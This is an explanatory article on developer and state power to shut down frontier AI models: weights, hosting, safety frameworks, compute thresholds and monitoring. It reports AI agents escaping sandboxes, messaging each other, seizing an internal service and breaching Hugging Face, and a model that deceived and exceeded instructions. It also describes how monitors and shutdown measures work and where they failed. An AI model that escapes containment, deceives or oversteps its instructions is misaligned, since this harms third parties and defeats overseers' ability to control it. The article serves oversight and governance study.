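# Developer control and state-mandated shutdown of frontier AI models

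## What it means to switch off a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini. These models write software, answer scientific questions and, when connected to other programs as "agents", carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Switching one off can mean ending its training, closing the service through which people reach it, or destroying the model itself. Since 2024, lawmakers in several countries have debated who should be able to do this. The debate intensified in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped their controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says "There's no single plug to pull", because companies can turn off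 individual servers but a large AI system runs across many of them.

### Training, weights and inference

A model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength called a weight. Developers, the companies or groups that train models, set these weights through training rather than writing a model's behaviour line by line. Software feeds the network huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The first phase, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

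Training produces a set of files that hold the model's weights. Anyone with a copy, suitable hardware and the accompanying code can run the model. Running it is called inference, in which the network uses its learned weights to turn a request into an answer. Inference needs far less computing power than training. The places that could run a given model are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it, as Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University.

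Stopping training leaves intact any weights the developer has already saved. Stopping inference takes the model out of use, but the files remain and someone can start it again. Shutdown is permanent only if every copy is deleted, which requires knowing about every copy.

A product is also different from the model inside it. ChatGPT combines several OpenAI models with a chat interface, web access and other software. If OpenAI closed ChatGPT, the same models could still answer requests from other companies' programs. Developers run models for their own internal work too, and outsiders see little of this use.

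### Hosted models and open-weight models

With a hosted model, the weights stay with the developer or its cloud partners, and users send requests over the internet. The developer or a partner controls the machines that handle these requests and can refuse any of them. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, copy and change the weights. The developer can stop offering the download but cannot recall the copies, and users can bypass the built-in safeguards through further training (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), the most detailed catalogue of shutdown measures, excludes open models from its scheme because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable" for them.

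How much open models limit the effect of a shutdown depends partly on how far they trail closed ones. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the UK government's AI institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds, switching off a hosted model because of its hacking ability would delay access to similar ability by months.

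Some arrangements fall in between. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a developer licenses closed weights to a mid-sized firm, which trains the model further and runs it on rented machines. The weights are not public, yet the developer has no operational control over the resulting agent. A shutdown depends on who controls the running copy, and that may not be the developer even when the weights are closed.

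### One hosted model, from cluster to customer

A hosted model such as Claude can depend on more than one company. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was using more than one million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, and that the two companies had together launched Project Rainier, one of the world's largest computing clusters. A new version is comparatively easy to stop while it is still in training. The developer can end the run or the cloud operator can disconnect the machines, and few outsiders depend on the unfinished model. Earlier versions would keep serving customers, though, and the unfinished model's saved weights would survive.

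The chip maker has less control. It can refuse to sell more chips, but it has no established way to stop those already in use. Axios cites a 2024 proposal from the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that run only with a valid operating licence. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall about a similar idea. Each data-centre chip would need a regular message from the authorities and would stop working without it.

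Once Claude is in service, it runs in several places at once. Customers can buy it on the three largest cloud platforms, those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic also rents capacity from SpaceX. The company has built software that distributes work across these suppliers and their different chips (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The arrangement lowers costs and reduces dependence on any one supplier. It also means that one cloud operator acting alone could remove only part of the service. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also Anthropic's investors, customers and competitors. If one of them disconnected Claude, it would be cutting off a rival and damaging its own investment, which makes it an awkward choice as an independent safeguard.

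More than 100,000 customers were running Claude through Amazon's service alone in April 2026. A customer can remove the model from its own product without affecting anyone else's. If Anthropic withdrew Claude altogether, every product would lose the functions that depend on it, unless its maker had a substitute ready. Some effects of Claude's work would remain in either case. Software it has written keeps running without it, and an agent may have obtained passwords or accounts that its operators do not know about.

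The state mostly acts through these same companies, by ordering one of them to use the means it has. Its most direct alternative is to cut the electricity, but Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do so both swiftly and lawfully. They also note two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost the grid. They place grid disconnection last in a sequence of six responses, after monitoring, revoking the agent's credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the facility and cutting its network links. They see a case for it only when a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that someone can locate and no developer can stop the software.

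### Measures short of deletion

O'Brien and colleagues list some twenty measures that a developer can combine, whereas in public discussion people tend to picture a single on/off switch. The table groups the main measures from mildest to most drastic.

| Measure | What the developer does | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | Caps the number of requests or outputs in a given time | All users keep access, at a lower rate |
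| Cutting off one user | Blocks an account, an address or a group | Service to everyone else |
| Disabling one ability | Filters certain outputs, or removes tools such as web browsing | All other uses; the ability may remain in the weights |
| Suspending | Halts access or powers down the machines for a time | Copies at other sites; service can resume later |
| Withdrawing from the market | Ends customers' access, sometimes to earlier versions too | Internal use, unless the decision covers it |
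| Deleting the weights | Destroys the files and associated systems | Any copy outside the developer's reach |

The milder measures need better information. To block one user, the developer must know which user is causing the harm, and people who reach the model through another company's product are hard to identify. A full suspension does not require this information, but it affects every user. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a sudden withdrawal could cost lives or do serious economic damage. One remedy they suggest is a list of approved users, such as emergency services, who keep access when others lose it.

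Early withdrawals are a poor guide to how much disruption switching off a frontier model would cause. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it. Far more depends on a model with 100,000 business customers, and the same authors worry that companies will become less willing to pull models as dependence grows.

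### Capability, order and trigger

Arguments about "kill switches" often conflate three separate questions: who must have the technical means to stop a model, who may order a shutdown, and what event, shown by what evidence, justifies the order. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) criticize US proposals for leaving unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off, and when it would be justified.

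An off-switch can exist well before anyone decides to use it. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, said that building one would give governments the technical, institutional and legal means to restrict AI development if the political will appeared, but would not itself shut development down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) likewise treats a coordinated international halt as something governments might prepare in advance. This makes a duty to build the switch easier to accept for people who disagree about when to use it. The duty still carries risk because a switch can attract misuse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the hacking of shutdown infrastructure among the problems still to solve.

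A government can also have the power to give orders without settled rules for using it. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) recounts how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, which led to a worldwide shutdown because the company could not check nationality at scale. An order can also go to someone unable to carry it out. *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, stresses that the party with technical control over a switch may not be the developer. Whoever issues an order has to establish where the incident originates, what the least disruptive way to halt it is, who controls that measure, and how to verify that it worked.

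The trigger is probably the hardest of the three to write down. The people in charge may have to decide before they know all the facts, so the default matters a great deal. Under OpenAI's new internal procedure, as Axios describes it, when automated monitoring flags dangerous behaviour by an agent, staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. A court that required proof of danger first would by default let the activity continue, so the same evidence could lead to the opposite result.

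### Training compute as a legal threshold

Any law on frontier models must also specify which models it covers. Legislators usually rely on training compute, the total number of floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. FLOPS means floating-point operations per second, a measure of hardware speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites 10²⁰ FLOPS as a typical proposed threshold for a cluster. At that speed, a training run would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 28 hours and 10²⁶ FLOP in just under twelve days. Real runs take longer because hardware rarely works at its full rated speed.

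*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) compares the two compute thresholds that matter in current law. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP, while California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold that a US executive order also used until January 2025. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP during 2025, according to a summary of the International AI Safety Report on the legal blog Inside Privacy.

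*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives three practical reasons for basing a threshold on compute: fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring it, a developer can estimate it before the model exists, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to check it. Capabilities, by contrast, can't be tested until the model exists. A high threshold also covers few developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

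Training compute, however, is a crude measure of danger. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same number of operations, and developers increasingly improve results by using more computing power when a model runs, which the training total does not include. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months. At that pace, the tenfold gap between the European and Californian thresholds equals about 20 months of growth. The paper also criticizes regulators' dependence on figures that developers report themselves.

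The California report concludes that compute thresholds, if legislators use them at all, may work best as an easy first filter for developers who deserve closer scrutiny. *Beyond Training* (2026) reaches a similar view and adds that such thresholds do not govern what happens after training. A compute threshold can therefore identify which developers must maintain an off-switch, but not when they should use it, because the amount of compute used in training gives no information about an incident that begins months after release.

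### Two positions on who should decide

One side of the debate would leave the decision mainly to developers because they know their systems best, hold the usage records and can act fastest. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" where a company controls the servers. An outside authority first has to learn of the problem, find the right machines and, if the company resists, probably go to court.

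The other side points to money and accountability. According to Forlini, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing power. It has also committed to spending at least $542 billion on compute and infrastructure. Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that its customers can leave at any time. A long suspension would reduce Anthropic's income while it still had bills to pay. Vermeer thinks the local switch is easy to build but that the incentives discourage using it.

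Anthropic has tried to reduce that pressure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, describes a legal duty to weigh the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. It also describes a trust of financially disinterested members that can generally elect a majority of the board. The founders' company will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. These arrangements may well make a costly shutdown easier to approve, but no voter can remove the trustees or the founders.

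## Developers' own commitments to stop

Developers publish safety frameworks that state which risks they test for and when they will add safeguards, delay a model or stop. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, though no law required them to. Several US states and the European Union have since adopted rules that call for such frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the state bills that became law largely mirror existing industry practice. Companies therefore still choose most of the thresholds and decide what happens when a model reaches one.

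### From a named danger to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) names three areas in which a model could create new risks of severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The company tests its models in these areas and compares the results with two written thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it has committed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

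Each step leaves room for judgement. A test can miss an ability, and people can disagree about whether the results meet a threshold written in words, so the burden of proof matters. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, which it thought could miss new risks or prove too cautious. Its staff instead had to make the case that a model was still far enough from a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also no longer lists the safeguards that future models will need. The company now recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained, and it concedes that developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment.

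### The shared promise made in Seoul

At an AI summit hosted by Britain and South Korea in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies jointly agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the UK government. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a framework stating the level at which it would deem severe risks "intolerable" and how it would stay below that level. If safeguards could not keep the risk low enough, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

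That wording covers training as well as release, which makes it stronger on paper than most of what the same companies have written since. But each signatory set its own limit and judged for itself whether a model had crossed it. A company that later raised or reinterpreted its limit would not clearly have broken the promise, and there was no penalty for breaking it. According to the UK government, companies would take input on the limits from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish the limits. More companies had joined by then, and CSIS counts 20 signatories.

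### Who decides inside the company

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. They then inform the board and the company's trust. The board and trust must approve the assessment only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that rivals' models already pose. The trust can also request an outside review, but the reviewers' comments are not binding.

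At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision. Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal governance body reviews a "safety case", a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before a model with dangerous capabilities goes on general release. In September 2025 the company extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses. None of the three companies gives a government or an outside evaluator a veto.

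| | Anthropic (July 2026 text) | OpenAI (April 2025 text) | Google DeepMind (2025 texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal group | Internal governance body |
| Who else has a say | Board and trust, if the case rests on rivals' risks | Board, which can reverse a decision | Other bodies within Google |
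| Promise to pause | Firm only in two situations that depend on rivals | Halt at Critical until safeguards are specified | A hold is one possible response |
| Allowance for rivals | Makes no commitment to follow its industry-wide recommendations alone, though it expects to meet some of them | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them | Adoption may depend on what others do |

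### How the promise to pause weakened

Anthropic's original policy came closest to an unconditional promise. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, the company wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also describes a commitment to pause both development and deployment. The 2024 rewrite relaxed the testing rules but kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

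Other developers changed the wording of their commitments in 2025. Google DeepMind had said in 2024 that it would put deployment or development on hold, or add further protocols, if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it said its response "may" involve a hold, and that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other organisations did the same. OpenAI, which had said it would release no model above "medium risk", changed its policy in April. Fortune (2025) reported that it would now release high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI made this conditional on first confirming that the risk had really changed, announcing the adjustment and keeping its own safeguards at a more protective level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness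 Framework*, a critique published at the time, called the new structure more sensible but said the document was not "much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not stated how sure it needed to be that safeguards worked.

Anthropic removed its general promise to stop on February 24, 2026. Firstpost reported that the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Its policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company writes that it "cannot commit" to following those recommendations on its own.

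Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic had such a model, or soon would, and had clear evidence that no competitor was close, it would delay until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had good safety measures, it would delay until its own were at least as good.

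Anthropic's policy does not promise a delay in the case between these, where the race is close and at least one competitor is careless, or where Anthropic cannot tell. This is plausibly when a delay would be most needed and hardest to arrange. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it may pause in other cases too, and it now writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to its executives.

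The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by any developer worthless. The first complaint is reasonable, because many people had relied on the commitment to pause as a firm promise. But Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy. Earlier versions also let it lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection, an exception that the 2026 rewrite made the general rule.

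### OpenAI holds back two models

OpenAI had to apply its own rules twice in the summer and autumn of 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. Staff had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were ready.

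Eleven days later, OpenAI had gone further by pausing its largest planned reinforcement learning run, a phase of training in which a model learns from rewards, and was preparing a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both Astra and the Hugging Face breach of July as reasons for the added urgency, though Astra played no part in the breach.

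These measures fell short of the complete halt that OpenAI had promised for Critical models without adequate safeguards, though it had not yet confirmed that this model was Critical. It did so on September 1, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the model as the first that the company has placed at that level. The threshold led to a partial pause of a few weeks, after which OpenAI launched the model in September as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards.

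OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On September 28, after the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan, OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back. These problems affected the model's main intended improvement over GPT-6 Astra, which Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes as handling tasks without human help.

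This is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes give up a planned release without being ordered to, but weaker evidence that a published framework can make it do so. Deception is not one of the three areas for which OpenAI has written thresholds, and outsiders cannot compare the results with a limit the company had set beforehand. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons not to release it. The company probably lost little by the decision, since GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old and Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) records the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

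Jain said the company wanted development to be safe "whether that's in the company, or when we ship it to users". Cancelling a release addresses only the second case. The weights of GPT-6.1 Astra still existed after the announcement, and OpenAI alone controlled their use.

### Anthropic meets its research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns the speed of AI development. If AI systems speed up the development of better ones, dangerous abilities could appear faster than anyone can test for them. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due largely to automation, and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration.

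A doubled pace means two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. A doubled pace would therefore bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a single year.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the risk report. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the models had not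 crossed the threshold. METR separately found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

The company announced its decision in documents for its planned sale of shares. On November 2 it warned investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10 it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much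 acceleration it expects, or when.

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Its policy lists the work it plans at this level: doing ambitious security research, logging all critical development activity and using AI to search the logs for threats, testing Claude's behaviour systematically, and improving its internal attempts to defeat its own safeguards. Anthropic must also obtain an outside review of any risk report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. It publishes these reports every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027. On November 10 it told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications", and on December 2 it listed the July version of the policy as current (Anthropic 2026).

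It is unclear whether even these rules fully apply yet. The duty to obtain a review and the promises to delay depend on having, or being about to have, a highly capable model. Anthropic based its November decision on a trend and has not named a model that crosses the threshold. Even if it names one, it will promise a delay only if it also has clear evidence that competitors are well behind, or strong evidence that all competitors at its level are safe. Neither seems likely in a close race. Early warnings based on forecasts are useful because results arrive late, but this one led to more monitoring and reporting while the research continued.

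### Knowledge and speed against self-revision

The case for leaving such decisions to developers rests partly on their knowledge of their own systems and their speed, which a regulator could hardly match. OpenAI went from an internal conclusion about Astra to a public announcement and new restrictions in one night. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out safeguards for each stage from training to release. Under these safeguards, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training takes place without an internet connection, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, and staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the instruction.

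Developers can also correct a bad rule. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stricter safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later the company judged that this ability, at the level it had originally specified, did not warrant those safeguards, and it changed the threshold to trigger further testing instead. A legislature that had copied the original rule would have had to amend a statute. In discussing the Seoul commitments, CSIS says that companies may prefer flexible frameworks because they want rules that fit their own products and organisation, not necessarily because they want to minimise safety.

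The same freedom lets a company change a rule when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023, and it adjusted the definition of the research threshold in both April and July 2026. Under the July wording, the threshold is not met if AI progress is steady or slowing, even when progress would be far slower without AI's help. A reasonable argument for this wording is that a steady trend need not lead to runaway acceleration. The change also did not stop Anthropic from declaring the threshold met four months later. But Anthropic wrote and revised the threshold that applied to it, and also decided whether it had been met. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

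Outside checks have become stronger, though they still depend on the companies' consent. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic planned changes to the report. For the August review, METR had access to extensive private data. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic also commissions a roughly annual review of whether it has followed its own procedures, but the review does not cover whether its decisions were right.

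OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a more intrusive pilot, begun in November, in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce examine its models and safeguards from a secure site inside the company. The terms include discussions with employees, disclosure of conflicts of interest and a way to settle disputes. An assessor on the premises is much more likely to notice a broken promise than a reader of published reports, but cannot enforce the promise, and OpenAI is free to end the pilot.

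### The competition argument in numbers

Safeguards take money and time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the additional computing power needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. A developer that adopts such safeguards, or stops altogether, may fall behind one that does neither. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for two developers, A and B. Higher numbers are better for the developer in question.

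| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A continues** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If developer B pauses, developer A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Continuing is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice, so both continue and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. A promise by A to pause alone does not solve the problem, because B would still continue and A would get 0.

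The argument fails if continuing carries a large enough expected loss. Suppose a developer that continues expects to lose 2 through lawsuits, departing customers or damage to its own systems. Continuing then brings it 2 if the rival pauses and −1 if the rival continues, while pausing still brings 3 and 0. Pausing is now the better choice in both cases, as it would be with any expected loss greater than 1. Liability or fines could therefore make a voluntary promise much easier to keep.

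If that loss is removed and overtaking a paused rival is worth only 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers would wait for the rival's next model, each developer does best by copying the other. It gets 3 rather than 2 by pausing when the rival pauses, and 1 rather than 0 by continuing when the rival continues. Good evidence about what the rival is doing may then be enough to keep both paused. Anthropic's promise to match competitors that have strong safety measures makes sense in this situation, if Anthropic can find out what those measures are.

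Anthropic's version of the argument concerns public safety more than profit. It fears that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledges that this had not yet happened when it rewrote its policy. The argument is also much weaker for dangers that come from a developer's own systems. If a company's agents can break out of a test environment, stopping them removes that danger whatever other companies do.

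OpenAI's decisions about Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra count against the strongest form of the claim, that no developer can risk stopping alone. Its rivals kept working throughout both interruptions. The interruptions were short, however, and give little reason to expect that a company would accept a year's delay.

### Appeals for a common pace

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted a way to reach the table's outcome in which both developers pause, rather than rely on each company to act alone.

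Their employers have since moved in the same direction, with reservations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September and later proposed legislation. On Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the company's prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, however, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will accept the rest of the pacing programme only if the whole industry does. He also notes that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this. Anthropic is therefore telling investors that its future depends on the same activity its threshold is meant to monitor.

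OpenAI takes a similar view of pacing. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers combined with government measures that change their incentives. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day OpenAI confirmed the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration. Elsewhere, OpenAI has said it will work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support".

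The US government has so far backed a voluntary scheme. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

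Under the scheme, unlike the Seoul commitments, an administration sets dates and asks for auditors. That makes ignoring it politically riskier, even without a legal penalty. But a deadline for hiring an auditor does not oblige a company to pause a model. The auditors are also due a month before the standards, so their first work will probably have to rely on the frameworks the companies wrote for themselves.

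## Finding out in time: monitoring and incident reporting

A power to stop a model can be used only after someone learns that something has gone wrong. With a hosted model, most of the evidence starts inside the developer's systems, and a public authority sees it only if the developer, a victim, an employee or an outside investigator passes it on. The best-documented test of this arrangement came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. Hugging Face made the first report to a public authority, without knowing whose agents had attacked it.

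### What developers can watch

Usage records show which accounts sent which requests and what the model answered. They help a developer catch a customer who misuses a model, but the developer needs records of internal deployment to catch a model that misbehaves inside the company, in training runs, tests and everyday coding. Security logs record unusual network traffic, new administrator accounts and attempts to copy model weights.

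Developers can also monitor the model's own behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Automated monitors check this text and the model's actions for deception, cheating or attempts to get round safeguards. According to OpenAI's technical report on the breach, before July the company had concentrated this monitoring on internal coding rather than research work. Its tests of hacking ability, for which it deliberately switched off some safeguards, were therefore outside the main focus.

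OpenAI now wants to monitor every task in which a model has access to tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. Staff then have another 30 minutes, as described earlier, to rule out a false alarm, so a pause should follow within about an hour of the flag if the company meets both targets. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but no outsider has confirmed the estimate. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

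### From first signs to shutdown

The breach grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet and separate from one another. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

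| Date (2026) | What happened | Who noticed, and the response |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Agents in training leave messages for one another and reach the internet | An internal team sees some of this activity |
| June 26–27 | Agents take administrator control of an internal software service | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the test and advise that the test need not stop |
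| July 4–7 | The service fails under the agents' activity | Staff discover the compromise, rebuild the service and resume testing on July 7 |
| July 8 | Agents get back onto the internet and set up a new message board | OpenAI does not notice |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI does not notice |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI agent | Hugging Face has contained the attack and told law enforcement |
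| July 19 | Agents gain wide access to OpenAI's own research systems | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack | OpenAI informs Hugging Face, stops the test and begins containment |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role publicly | |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives | Staff find and stop one remaining version on July 29 |

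People at OpenAI saw part of the problem three times before the attack on Hugging Face began. The June 27 alert is the most telling, because the monitoring tool worked and staff correctly identified the source, but they decided to let the test run. A week later, other responders repaired the software service after finding that the agents had taken it over. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand that the agents were communicating with one another, and testing resumed after two days. OpenAI accepts that it could have acted sooner on some of these signals.

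The discovery on July 20 was also partly luck. The alert that led to it came from an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have taken much longer to recognise them as the attackers.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) records that the platform revoked the affected credentials and changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The platform's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The intruders reached five customer datasets. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or services.

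Containing the research model took more than stopping one test. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym test on July 20, but did not end all training and use of the model until July 25, and found another version on July 29. The company is now building tools to find and halt tests across the organisation by type of task or agent.

### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

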